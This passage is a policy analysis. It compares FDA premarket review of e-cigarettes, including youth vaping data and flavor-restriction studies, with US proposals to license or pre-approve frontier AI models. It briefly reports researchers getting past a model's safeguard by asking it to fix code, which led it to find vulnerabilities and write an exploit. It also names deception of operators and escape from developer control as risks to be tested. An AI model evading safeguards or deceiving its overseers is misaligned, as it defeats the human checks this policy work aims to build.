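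These results are encouraging, but they mostly concern what people think after reading a sentence in a study. Advisory committee members doubted that the claim would persuade many smokers to switch. In its order letter to ZYN's maker, *Modified Risk Granted Orders* (2026), the FDA also acknowledges uncertainty about how such claims affect young people, and it says the brand's event sponsorships and rewards program are tactics known to appeal to them.

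The company must therefore track use by people under 21 and whether customers switch completely from cigarettes or use both products. It must also test whether customers understand that the lower risk is relative to smoking and that they have to stop smoking completely to benefit. The FDA (2026) says it may withdraw the orders if youth use rises significantly.

A separate problem is that someone who hears that the FDA has authorized an e-cigarette could easily assume it passed a safety test like the one for medicines. The agency evidently worries about this. When it granted the first modified risk orders in 2019, it said that they did not mean the products were safe or "FDA approved", according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA grants first-ever modified risk orders to eight smokeless tobacco products*. ZYN's order letter likewise bars the company from implying approval. The consumer findings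 on General Snus and ZYN concern the wording of the claims, so they do not show how people interpret an authorization.

### What smokers are not told

The design makes sense as protection against more misleading claims like "light" on cigarettes. The company holds the data and profits from the claim, and a smoker who relies on a false one may lose years of life before anyone corrects it. It is also sensible to test the exact wording on consumers in advance, because accurate descriptions of the same product can leave very different impressions.

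The FDA authorizes an e-cigarette partly because smokers who switch to it will probably be better off, yet under this rule the company cannot tell them so. The FDA can, and does so in its announcements and technical reviews. But smokers are unlikely to have read JUUL's review, which is 92 pages long.

A second application is possible but unattractive for e-cigarette makers. ZYN's maker took more than 17 months after receiving its marketing orders to get permission for its claim, even with decades of research on a similar product. E-cigarette makers have no such research. They could ask for an exposure order, as Philip Morris did for IQOS, but higher youth use of e-cigarettes would probably make it harder for them to show a benefit to the population.

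Congress could let the FDA write one standard comparison with cigarettes for all authorized e-cigarettes and test it on smokers and teenagers before it appeared on any package. Companies would find it harder to exaggerate, and a small manufacturer would not need a second set of studies to tell customers what the FDA had already concluded. The wording would have to be cautious, because authorized products differ in risk and a general statement could make the most harmful ones seem safer than they are.

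## What did the rules do to youth vaping and adult smoking?

Congress told the FDA to judge each e-cigarette by how many smokers it would help quit and how many new users it would attract. The same test suits the rules as a whole. Since 2019, vaping among American students has fallen by about three-quarters, and smoking has kept falling among teenagers and adults. Nobody has shown how much of either change the premarket requirement caused.

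### The youth figures

In the National Youth Tobacco Survey, students in grades 6 to 12 report which tobacco products they used in the past 30 days. The 2025 round covered 23,630 students (Park-Lee, Dutra and colleagues, 2026, *Tobacco product use among middle and high school students*). The table shows the results for high school students.

| Survey | Vaping | Smoking | What changed since the last survey |
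|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1.5% | 15.8% | |
| 2012 | 2.8% | 14.0% | |
| 2013 | 4.5% | 12.7% | |
| 2014 | 13.4% | 9.2% | New wording of the vaping question |
| 2015 | 16.0% | 9.3% | New wording again |
| 2016 | 11.3% | 8.0% | |
| 2017 | 11.7% | 7.6% | Deeming rule takes effect |
| 2018 | 20.8% | 8.1% | FDA delays the application deadline to 2022 |
| 2019 | 27.5% | 5.8% | |
| 2020 | 19.6% | 4.6% | Age-21 law; FDA gives priority to flavored cartridges |
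| 2021 | 11.3% | 1.9% | Pandemic; some students answer from home |
| 2022 | 14.1% | 2.0% | FDA's mass denials begin |
| 2023 | 10.0% | 1.9% | |
| 2024 | 7.8% | 1.7% | |
| 2025 | about 7% (estimate) | 1.8% | |

The last vaping figure is an estimate because FDA's *National Youth Tobacco Survey* announcement gives only a combined rate for middle and high school students, 5.2%. In 2023 and 2024 the high school rate was about 1.3 times the combined rate. Commentators often overlook this difference. *The Kids Are Alright About Vaping, So Let's Fix the Grown-Ups* (Nocera, 2026) compares the high school rate in 2019, nearly 30%, with the combined rate in 2025, 5.2%, and the Reason article on Makary's resignation makes the same mistake. The combined rate still fell sharply, from 20% in 2019 (Science News, *Drop in vaping drives tobacco product use by U.S. youth*) to 5.2% in 2025.

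Of the students who still vaped in 2025, 41.2% did so on at least 20 of the past 30 days. Among students who vape daily, the share who had tried and failed to quit rose from about 28% in 2020 to 53% in 2024, according to Truth Initiative's *New Federal Study Highlights Progress on Youth E-Cigarette Use* (2026). Occasional users may therefore account for more of the decline in youth vaping than addicted users.

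Other surveys show less encouraging results for recent years. HealthDay's *Vaping More Popular Among Teen Girls Than Boys, Study Finds* (2026) describes a federal study in which regular vaping among girls aged 15 to 17 rose from nearly 5% in 2021 to just under 8% in 2024. In a separate survey of high school students, state vaping rates fell from an average of about 24% in 2019 but still averaged 14% to 17% in 2023, depending on whether the state restricted flavors. The surveys cover different ages and define vaping differently. The drop from the 2019 peak is well established, but its pace since 2021 is less certain.

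### Too many causes at once

Because of their timing, few of the changes in the table can be attributed to the policies listed there. Part of the 2014 jump may come from the new question. ALCS, an Altria subsidiary, notes that the new question may limit comparison with earlier years.

Health groups blamed the 2018 surge in youth vaping on the FDA's earlier decision to delay the application deadline. But even under the original timetable, JUUL and its competitors could have stayed on the market through the spring 2018 survey, and through the 2019 survey if they had applied on time. The delay may still have encouraged companies to expand, because they no longer faced an early review of their products.

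The largest one-year drop in youth vaping between comparable surveys came in 2020. The survey ended that March, just as schools were closing, so the pandemic cannot explain much of the drop. The FDA's policy on flavored cartridges had been in effect for only a few weeks by then. An outbreak of lung injuries among vapers had frightened the public in late 2019, JUUL had withdrawn its sweet flavors by November, and Congress had raised the legal age to 21 in December. *Youth Use of e-Cigarette Flavor and Device Combinations and Brands* notes that JUUL use also fell among young people in England and Canada, which had no comparable restrictions on devices.

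The FDA's mass denials began in August 2021, and the pandemic distorted the survey just before them, so researchers have no reliable figure for youth vaping in the year before the denials. The later decline also coincided with the FDA's "The Real Cost" campaign and with Truth Initiative's advertising and programs to help young people quit.

The trend in youth smoking is also hard to interpret. Daily Sabah reported that nearly 30% of high school students smoked 25 years before the 2024 survey, and that the rate had already fallen by about half before e-cigarettes became popular.

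### What happened among adults

The Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System, a telephone survey that states run with federal support, shows adults moving from cigarettes to e-cigarettes. The first row below comes from *Flavored E-Cigarette Sales Restrictions and Young Adult Tobacco Use* (Friedman, Pesko and Whitacre, 2024), and the others come from *State E-Cigarette Flavor Restrictions and Tobacco Product Use in Youths and Adults* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

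| Adults | Vaping | Smoking |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 18 to 29, in 31 states | 8.4% (2016) to 16.9% (2023) | 16.4% (2016) to 6.9% (2023) |
| Ages 25 and over, average of states without flavor restrictions | 4.0% (2019) to 6.6% (2023) | 18.5% (2015) to 13.9% (2023) |
| Ages 25 and over, average of states with them | 4.1% (2019) to 5.2% (2023) | 13.9% (2015) to 9.7% (2023) |

Among those aged 18 to 29, the share who used cigarettes or e-cigarettes barely changed, from 21.1% to 20.5%. The shift from smoking to vaping within that group is still a large gain for health if vaping is much less harmful. But the steady total makes the decline among high school students look less complete, because a 16-year-old who vaped in 2019 was 20 in 2023 and had left the school survey, perhaps without giving up vaping.

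### Do flavor restrictions lead to more smoking?

State laws offer a better test than national trends because some states restricted flavored e-cigarettes and others did not. Researchers measure how much vaping or smoking changed in the restricting states, then subtract the change in the other states over the same period. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced all states equally, such as the federal age-21 law. Researchers must assume that, without the restrictions, vaping and smoking would have changed by the same amount in both groups of states.

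The best-known results come from economists Abigail Friedman, Michael Pesko and their co-authors. *E-Cigarette Flavor Restrictions' Effects on Tobacco Product Sales* (Friedman, Liber and colleagues, 2026) matched flavor restrictions in seven states and more than 385 localities with retail sales from January 2018 to March 2023. For every standard 0.7-milliliter pod that stores did not sell because of a restriction, they sold 11 to 15 more cigarettes, or more than half a pack. Sales also rose for brands that underage smokers favor, though sales records do not show who bought the cigarettes.

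The 2024 study measured vaping and smoking among individuals rather than sales. In the 31 states with complete data, restrictions lowered daily vaping among 18- to 29-year-olds by an estimated 3.6 percentage points and raised daily smoking by 2.2 points (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 3.4), compared with the expected trend. Smoking still fell in these states, but less than expected.

Whether this tradeoff is good for health depends on how harmful vaping is. In a survey that Friedman and her co-authors cite, experts on average put vaping's effect on healthy life expectancy at 37% of smoking's. At that level, having 3.6 fewer daily vapers per hundred people prevents as much harm as having 1.3 fewer daily smokers, which is less than the harm from 2.2 additional smokers. The harm prevented would equal the harm added only if vaping were about 61% as harmful as smoking. This calculation leaves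 out occasional users and people under 18, the age group the restrictions mainly aim to protect.

Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern across six states. By 2023, smoking among 18- to 24-year-olds was 3.2 percentage points higher than expected. Among high school students, it was 1.8 points higher in 2021, but the difference in 2023 was small enough to be due to chance. The restrictions had no clear effect on student vaping in either year. Adults aged 25 and over vaped less by 2023 and did not measurably smoke more.

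The size of the smoking effect depends partly on whether one measures the decline in percentage points or as a proportion. In Cheng's averages, smoking among young adults fell from 12.1% to 6.3% in states without restrictions and from 6.7% to 3.8% in states with them. The declines were 5.8 and 2.9 points, which suggests that smoking in the restricting states would have fallen about three points further without the restrictions. As proportions, however, the declines were 48% and 43%. If the restricting states had matched the larger proportion, their rate would have been 3.5%, only 0.3 points lower than it was. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that smoking in these states may have been close to a floor.

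This weakens the estimate but does not refute it. Friedman and her co-authors got similar results after dropping the ten states with the most smokers at the start, and the sales study found an effect in the same direction. *Restricting Sales of Flavored Nicotine Vaping Products*, a 2026 draft by Davis, Friedman and Pesko, estimates that Canadian flavor restrictions raised cigarette sales by 9.6%. These studies share authors, though, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be. Cheng's team is separate, but it used the same telephone survey for adults.

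Restrictions seem to keep some young adults from starting to vape. *State-Level Flavored E-Cigarette Bans and Initiation Rates Among Youths and Adults* (Lin, Abdelfattah and colleagues, 2026) followed people who had never vaped. It found that bans in four states cut the share of 18- to 24-year-olds who started by about six percentage points, from 10.9% before the bans, though the confidence interval runs from roughly one to eleven points. It found no effect on adolescents. By contrast, *The Effect of E-Cigarette Flavor Bans on Tobacco Use* (Cotti and colleagues) estimated that restrictions reduced frequent vaping among students by 1.2 to 2.5 points, but also found signs of an unintended effect.

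### Studies that found no such switch

Several other studies did not find that restricting e-cigarettes increased smoking. Cheng and colleagues cite work by Hawkins and colleagues in which state restrictions were associated with less vaping and less smoking among adults aged 18 to 59. In *The impact of two state-level approaches*, Satchell and colleagues found no significant rise in New Jersey's cigarette sales after its ban on flavored e-cigarettes. In *Impact of Massachusetts law prohibiting flavored tobacco products sales*, Ali, King and colleagues (2022) found that cigarette sales fell significantly in Massachusetts, but that state had also banned menthol cigarettes. Smokers there could not go back to buying menthols from a local shop, so the drop may reflect the ban on both products more than the ban on flavored e-cigarettes alone.

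Some customers switch to another e-cigarette instead. After Washington, New York and Rhode Island restricted flavored e-cigarette sales, the increase in tobacco-flavored e-cigarette sales equaled 41% to 49% of the drop in total e-cigarette sales, according to *Evaluation of Statewide Restrictions on Flavored e-Cigarette Sales in the US*.

Studies of Maryland's policy, which covered disposables and cartridges but exempted menthol and refillable devices, reached different conclusions about smoking. Friedman and her co-authors found that both daily vaping and smoking fell among 18- to 29-year-olds there. Cheng and colleagues, who studied a younger group, found more smoking than expected among Marylanders aged 18 to 24. With conflicting findings from only one state, the evidence that copying the policy would reduce vaping without increasing smoking is at most suggestive.

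The evidence on the FDA's own 2020 cartridge policy is weak, but it shows no clear sign that the policy kept adults smoking or led former smokers to relapse. Kasza, Rivard and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Electronic Nicotine Delivery Systems or Cigarette Smoking*, followed 876 adults who both smoked and vaped in 2019. By late 2020, 23.4% of those who had used fruit-flavored cartridges had quit smoking, compared with 26.4% of those who had used other e-cigarettes. Among 137 people who had recently quit, about 30% in each group had gone back to cigarettes. The samples were too small to rule out a substantial effect in either direction.

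The policy also did not stop these adults from using flavored vapes. Among those who smoked and vaped, use of fruit-flavored disposables rose from 4.0% to 14.5% within a year. Similarly, teenagers who had used sweet-flavored cartridges in 2019 were as likely as other young vapers to be vaping in 2021, and 84% of those still vaping had changed flavor or device. The lack of an increase in smoking may simply mean that people found another flavored vape.

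### What the first state directories achieved

State directories, which limit shops to selling listed products, come closest to enforcing premarket review at the point of sale. *E-Cigarette Directory Laws, Sales, and Product Availability From 3 Early-Adopting US States* (Ali, Mahoney and colleagues, 2026) compared Alabama, Oklahoma and Louisiana with weighted combinations of other states with similar earlier trends.

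State directories had no detectable effect on nicotine sales in Alabama or Oklahoma, though the uncertainty range for Alabama runs from a 35% fall to a 71% rise. In Louisiana, sales were 63% below the expected level in July 2024, eight months after the state published its directory. They had recovered completely by April 2025, although stores still carried only about half as many different products as expected. Sales of menthol cartridges had risen in the meantime, mostly because of the unauthorized menthol version of Vuse Alto.

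By then, products missing from the directories made up 92% of e-cigarette sales in Alabama and just over half in the other two states. Louisiana's early results suggest that a directory can change what shops sell, at least for a time. The researchers suspect that enforcement weakened, but the states publish little about enforcement. The data exclude sales by vape shops and websites, and the study did not measure how many people vaped or smoked.

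### The effect nobody has measured

None of this research measures the effect of premarket review itself. The requirement applied to the whole country at once, so researchers can't compare states with and without it. The FDA also never fully enforced it.

State flavor restrictions are an imperfect substitute for studying FDA review because they remove a flavor regardless of the evidence about it, while review lets a company keep a product by proving its benefit. Review also affects toxicity, device design and how quickly new models reach smokers, which flavor studies do not measure. Full enforcement of the law in September 2021 would have removed every e-cigarette from the market, because the FDA had not yet authorized any. Massachusetts came close to testing the effects of such a removal when it banned all e-cigarette sales in September 2019, but a permanent flavor law replaced the ban within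 three months.

The answer also depends on what premarket review is compared with. It could have done more good than no regulation but less than product standards with strict age checks. To judge the policy, researchers would have to estimate what JUUL, the importers and the tobacco companies would have sold under each alternative, and they can't settle that with the existing data.

### What each side infers from the fall in youth vaping

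Supporters of strict rules see a success and can point to the FDA's crackdown on flavored products. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2026) called the progress in reducing youth tobacco use "a remarkable public health success story" but warned that such use remains a serious problem. However, most student vapers still used a product that the rules were supposed to remove. In 2025, 64.1% of them reported using Geek Bar, an unauthorized brand, according to Tobacco Reporter's *Geek Bar Leads with Youth Vapers* (2026).

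Critics draw the opposite conclusion. Nocera argues that illegal vapes are on sale in every flavor and that "Kids could buy them, but don't." He concludes that the fight over flavors now matters mainly to adults. Pesko told the Yale Daily News that e-cigarettes are "over-regulated to the point that it is detrimental to public health" (*Yale-led study shows that e-cigarette bans boost traditional cigarette sale*).

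Nocera is right that wide availability has not been enough to keep youth vaping high, but the rules may still have had an effect. They can make a product more expensive, harder to advertise, or absent from chain stores near schools even if it remains on sale. JUUL stopped selling its most popular flavors while the FDA was threatening to act against them, and no illegal disposable brand has since brought youth vaping back to its 2019 level. The FDA's pressure on one large, visible company may have reduced youth vaping more than its formal review of applications did, though no study has separated the two effects. Low youth vaping under a partly enforced ban also does not show what would happen if flavored products became legal, cheap and widely advertised.

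## What would proposals to license or pre-approve AI models require?

Some researchers, legislators and heads of AI companies want the government to review frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, before the public can use them. Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The many proposals differ in whether the government would license the company, approve each model, require tests and keep the power to block a model, or leave the review to an industry-funded body.

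### A license for the developer

Under a developer license, the government decides who may build AI. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington State, released such a plan on October 1, 2026, modeled on the federal charters of national banks. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), Congress would have to approve any AI company valued at $1 billion or more, and a new federal authority would charter smaller ones. Companies would have to seek reapproval every ten years, and executives would certify safety and compliance each quarter under penalty of perjury.

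Many of the plan's conditions apply to the company rather than its models. A company could own AI systems or the infrastructure they run on, but not both, and its board would have to include a union representative. High-risk systems would also need federal approval before release. In late November the plan was still a framework rather than a bill, and it did not define "AI company", so it was unclear exactly who would need a charter.

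Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a stricter bill in September. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would license laboratories, and companies would need its permission before training an advanced model, according to The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison*. The department's secretary would decide which models count as advanced and could change the threshold. The worst violators could go to prison for up to 20 years. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that the bill would also ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until the department exists.

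A license gives the regulator some control over what a company does between releases, such as how it secures its models and uses them internally. It provides much less information about any one model, because a well-run company can still build a dangerous one.

### Approval of each model

Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out in detail how a regulator could approve models one at a time. The plan adapts the process by which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft:

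1. **Before training.** A company that plans to use more than a set amount of computing power applies for permission to train. It describes the model, the timetable and the capabilities it expects, and the regulator verifies its safety and security measures.
2. **During training.** The regulator monitors progress. It writes a list of requirements that the model must meet before release, and the company plans an experiment for each one.
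3. **After training.** The company runs the experiments, and the regulator checks the results against the list.
4. **Release and after.** If the model passes, the regulator issues a document that sets the legal conditions of its release and the safety measures that must continue.

The process starts early partly because someone could steal a dangerous model before it goes on sale. Salvador thinks the approach is feasible because few companies can afford to train frontier models and they all use similar development methods.

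Most of the difficulty is in the list of requirements. It has to be specific enough to test and complete enough to make release safe, and someone must then develop reliable experiments for every item. Salvador counts writing the list and developing the experiments as two of five major challenges. The other three are that companies may use a model internally without permission, that computing power is a weak guide to how dangerous a model is, and that the rules would burden American innovation. *Certified Safe* therefore asks governments and companies to improve their tests and start defining "ready for release" well before any such law takes effect.

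### Mandatory testing with a power to block

A government can require AI models to be tested without making their release depend on the results. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced that September, would cover any system trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Its developer would have to join a Department of Energy testing program and hand over code, training data and the model itself on request. A developer that released a system without doing so would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

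The program would test for events such as loss of control or deception of human operators, then give the company a report. But the bill sets no pass mark, so a company that had cooperated fully could release its model even after a terrible report. The bill's purpose is to gather evidence, and it gives the department 360 days to recommend a permanent system to Congress, which could include licenses. The bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so the ban would not cover internal use.

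In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls for mandatory testing by a qualified third party for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that presents unacceptable risks. He compares this with the FAA.

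The accompanying framework from Anthropic (2026) is milder than that comparison suggests. An aircraft maker has to wait for a certificate, but the framework does not clearly require an outside evaluator to finish its work before a new model goes on sale. The evaluator would regularly examine a company's models and review its latest risk report, which the company would publish at least every six months. The government agency could seek fines, bar further releases or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Under one safeguard Anthropic offers, the agency could act only on a finding in the company's or evaluator's reports or on a failure to carry out the evaluation properly, not on its own assessment of risk.

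The rules would apply only to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on research and development.

In October, Anthropic circulated a draft bill on when the government could block an AI model. According to CNA, citing Politico, the model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent danger of causing more than $1 billion in damage or leaving more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators, whom the AI companies could pay, would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Department of Commerce, which would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No disclosed incident has yet done harm on that scale, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes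 Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), so the judge would probably have to rule on a prediction of harm.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. That bill would let the commerce secretary issue an emergency order to stop the development, internal use or release of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working on another bill that would let the government block unsafe models. Under a plan that OpenAI published in June, the evaluator could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

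### Review by an industry-funded body

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed on July 14, 2026, that a new standards body test AI models for cyber and biological dangers and for deceptive behavior. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. TechCentral reported that AI companies would fund the body, but independent technical experts would hold most of its board seats.

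Under the plan from DeepMind's Hassabis, companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before its maker could deploy it in the United States. Each model would then need approval from a private body, which could also coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026).

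The heads of Microsoft and OpenAI welcomed the plan, and Elon Musk called it a good starting point. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, was more critical. He pointed out that comparable international banking bodies worked because breaking their rules carried real penalties, and that under voluntary compliance "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard".

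| Proposal | Who decides | When | On what evidence | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayapal charter | Congress or a new authority | Before operating, then every 10 years | Company structure and certifications, plus tests of high-risk systems | No right to operate |
| Sanders-Casar bill | New federal department | Before training | Criteria that the department sets | Up to 20 years in prison |
| *Certified Safe* | Regulator | Before training and before release | Experiments against a list of requirements | No training or no release |
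| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Nobody, once the company takes part | Before release | Energy Department tests without a pass mark | At least $1 million a day for not taking part |
| Anthropic draft bill | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Release or use | Evaluators' reports of imminent risk | Suspension |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | Development, internal use or release | Finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Emergency order |
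| Hassabis plan | Industry-funded body | Up to 30 days before release | Technical tests | None at first, later no US release |

The proposals also differ in what happens if the regulator does nothing. Under *Certified Safe*, the Sanders-Casar bill and the later stage of the Hassabis plan, the model stays off the market. Under Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act, it stays on the market unless the government shows that it is dangerous. Only the first group fits the usual definition of approval regulation, although people on both sides compare all these plans with the FAA or the FDA.

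### What the US government did in 2026

The executive order on advanced AI that President Trump signed on June 2 expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Companies may give the government up to 30 days to examine a powerful new model before they share it with trusted partners, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. An earlier version of the order allowed 90 days. The National Security Agency runs classified tests to help determine which models are "covered frontier models," because the order does not define the term.

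The White House said that the president, unlike the top-down Biden administration, works "hand-in-hand with American industry", according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026). The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) described the order as voluntary in form but noted how extensive a system for reviewing models it sets up.

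Ten days later, Anthropic cut off access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Days after their launch, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had placed them under export controls, which Congress designed mainly for physical goods. Researchers at Amazon had got around one of Fable 5's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, they simply asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It found vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that weaker rival models could do the same. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

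OpenAI apparently released its next model, GPT-5.6, to only a small group of American companies at the government's request. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, described both episodes as proof that the order had created "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". His main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to pass. He predicted that without a standard, the government would refuse every request for a general release. Ball begins by saying that nothing in the piece is "an official or unofficial view of OpenAI", which suggests he has a tie to a company the restrictions affected.

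Ball's description is fair about the effect but not about the law. The order did not authorize either restriction, and the Fable 5 controls came after release. But a company that has watched the government switch off a competitor's model will find it hard to refuse a request. His prediction was too pessimistic, since Fable 5 came back within three weeks. The model's return does not answer his complaint about unpublished requirements, because Anthropic said it had negotiated without rules or a protocol.

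The administration has otherwise relied mainly on voluntary measures, including the White House accord of September 29. In July it was also reviewing a proposal based on FINRA, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026).

Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the November elections. Trahan has been rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her new version would override only weaker state laws and would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Trump remains president, so Crowell & Moring considered the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

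### The case for approval, and the case against

Supporters of approval point out that AI companies know far more about their models than the government or the public does. Competition also tempts companies to skimp on safety, since they collect the profits while everyone bears the risks. A check before release matters most for open models, because their makers publish the files needed to run them and nobody can recall the copies once they are circulating.

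**No agreed tests.** Opponents reply that a regulator cannot judge a model without knowing what makes one safe. Several supporters concede much of this. Anthropic's framework says that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist", and Amodei thinks a binding law written in 2023 or 2024 might well have missed the real dangers. Ball argues that developers learn which safeguards work only when large numbers of people use a model, so delaying its release also delays that evidence. A limited release could supply some of the evidence, but not from the full range of users.

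How much a delay in approval costs a company depends heavily on whether the rule covers everyone and whether the regulator keeps to its deadline. Ball says that companies recover much of a model's enormous training cost in the few months before rivals catch up. If that lead lasts a hypothetical four months, a company that waits 30 days while its rivals do not loses a quarter of it. If every competitor waits as long, the lead mostly just starts later.

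**Advantage to incumbents.** Wheeler warned that a process limited to the companies "solves the companies' problems". Anthropic's size thresholds and Hassabis's exemption for start-ups would spare small firms the expense until they grew large enough to compete at the frontier. Ball worries more about users, because if only a hundred or so approved companies can use the best models, organizations that already hold economic and political power will gain the most.

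**Foreign competition.** Trump withdrew a draft of his order in May because he feared it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Hassabis wants his tests to cover every frontier model, including foreign ones, but he has not explained how an American body would make Chinese developers submit to them. The United States could bar American companies from selling a foreign model, but it would have much more trouble stopping people from downloading one.

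Some critics object to the power itself. After the Fable 5 shutdown, the R Street Institute warned that the government could now use export controls against any company "that becomes inconvenient". Anthropic's draft bill would address this concern by requiring a judge's order and barring every other agency from suspending a model. The Hassabis plan would add published tests, but by itself would leave the government's existing powers in place.

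## Which lessons carry over to AI, and where does the comparison fail?

People who argue about an "FDA for AI" nearly always mean the part of the FDA that reviews medicines. Out of Control's essay *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues against licensing with examples from heart drugs, AIDS treatments and Covid tests. Supporters of approval cite the agency's success with drugs. *What Does the FDA Do*, from the AI policy research group AI Now Institute, calls the broad analogy "a blunt instrument". Nobody appears to have published a detailed comparison between AI licensing and the FDA's record on e-cigarettes, so the parallels below are an original argument, based on one industry's history.

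### Rules that arrive after the products

The FDA's premarket rule took effect when e-cigarettes had been on sale for about nine years, so the agency had to either remove them from the market or tolerate illegal products. Congress would face a similar choice with AI. Businesses already rely on frontier models, so requiring approval for all of them from the law's first day would cut off services in daily use. If Congress exempted existing models instead, it would repeat the problem of the 2007 predicate date, which let old cigarettes stay on sale while newer and probably less harmful products needed permission. An older model with weak safeguards could stay available while a safer successor waited for review. Developers would also have a reason to rush models out before the cutoff.

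The main difference is how long the products stay on the market. A company can still sell a cigarette brand from 2006, but AI models "often come and go in just 10-15 months", according to Out of Control. If that is right, most exempt models would be out of date within a year and a half, which is less than the two years the FDA originally gave e-cigarette makers just to apply. An exemption for AI would do lasting damage mainly if a developer kept updating an exempt model to avoid review, or had already published the model's weights, the files needed to run it.

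### A standard without agreed tests

Congress told the FDA to protect public health without saying what evidence would prove that a product did so, and the agency began demanding comparisons between flavors ten months after applications were due. A law against "unacceptable" AI risk would leave even more undefined, because the FDA could at least measure chemicals and count smokers who quit. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote in Hyperdimensional that an AI safety standard produced in June 2026 might be irrelevant by September. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, said that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that it is getting harder to understand why they act as they do.

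An AI regulator would also have to choose a comparator, as the FDA did with flavors. Anthropic defended Fable 5 by showing that weaker rival models could do the same things. Bates, in *FDA vape regulation "untethered from reality"*, argues that a regulator should compare a technology with what would happen without it, rather than with an ideal world. By that reasoning, a model that adds little to what attackers can already obtain should pass. This is sensible for any one model, but each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so small increases in risk could add up to a large one without any model failing. The law would need to specify whether the regulator should judge the added risk or the total.

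The AI regulator's job could be easier in two ways. The FDA has to weigh adults who quit smoking against teenagers who start vaping, with no agreed way to compare the two. Under several AI proposals, a regulator would assess only whether a model creates certain grave dangers, such as help with biological weapons, so it could set a limit without putting a value on the model's benefits. Testing can also be faster. A trial of whether smokers switch to e-cigarettes takes six months, whereas *Certified Safe* notes that some AI tests cost a lot to build but little to repeat.

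A broader standard would lose part of that advantage. AI Now Institute's *What Can We Learn from the FDA Model for AI Regulation* argues that regulators must ask whether AI's benefits outweigh its harms, and that clear evidence of specific benefits is lacking. If Congress adopted that test, the regulator would have to do the same kind of balancing that made the FDA's decisions on flavors hard to predict.

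### Few developers, but models that keep changing

The bulk filings that swamped the FDA in 2020 have little bearing on AI, because so few companies develop frontier models. Slow review of serious applications is more relevant. The FDA took about twice as long as the law allows to decide on a small, prioritized group of nicotine pouches. AI review also depends on a small pool of experts. At the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing office, officials hired a director who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, then fired him within days, according to Ball in Hyperdimensional. He adds that the rest of the staff were reportedly under a stop-work order during much of that spring's alarm over powerful models. Even a handful of applications could stall in such an office.

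Updates could also add to the regulator's workload. Under tobacco law, any change in design makes a new product, which is why JUUL kept selling an old device for years. AI developers change their models after release to fix faults and block misuse. Suppose that five developers each offer four models and update every model monthly. The regulator would have 20 original models to review, plus 240 updates a year if it reviewed those too.

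*Certified Safe* would require a developer to repeat a large, representative sample of its tests after fine-tuning, which is further training that adjusts a finished model. This is a reasonable precaution during an application, but applying it to every update after release could delay an urgent security fix. Exempting all updates would be worse, because a company could get a version with strong safeguards approved and then weaken them. Congress could let developers release security fixes immediately and test them afterward, while requiring prior review of changes that add capabilities or weaken safeguards. The developer would usually classify each change first, so the regulator would need to check some of those decisions.

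### Definitions that invite redesign

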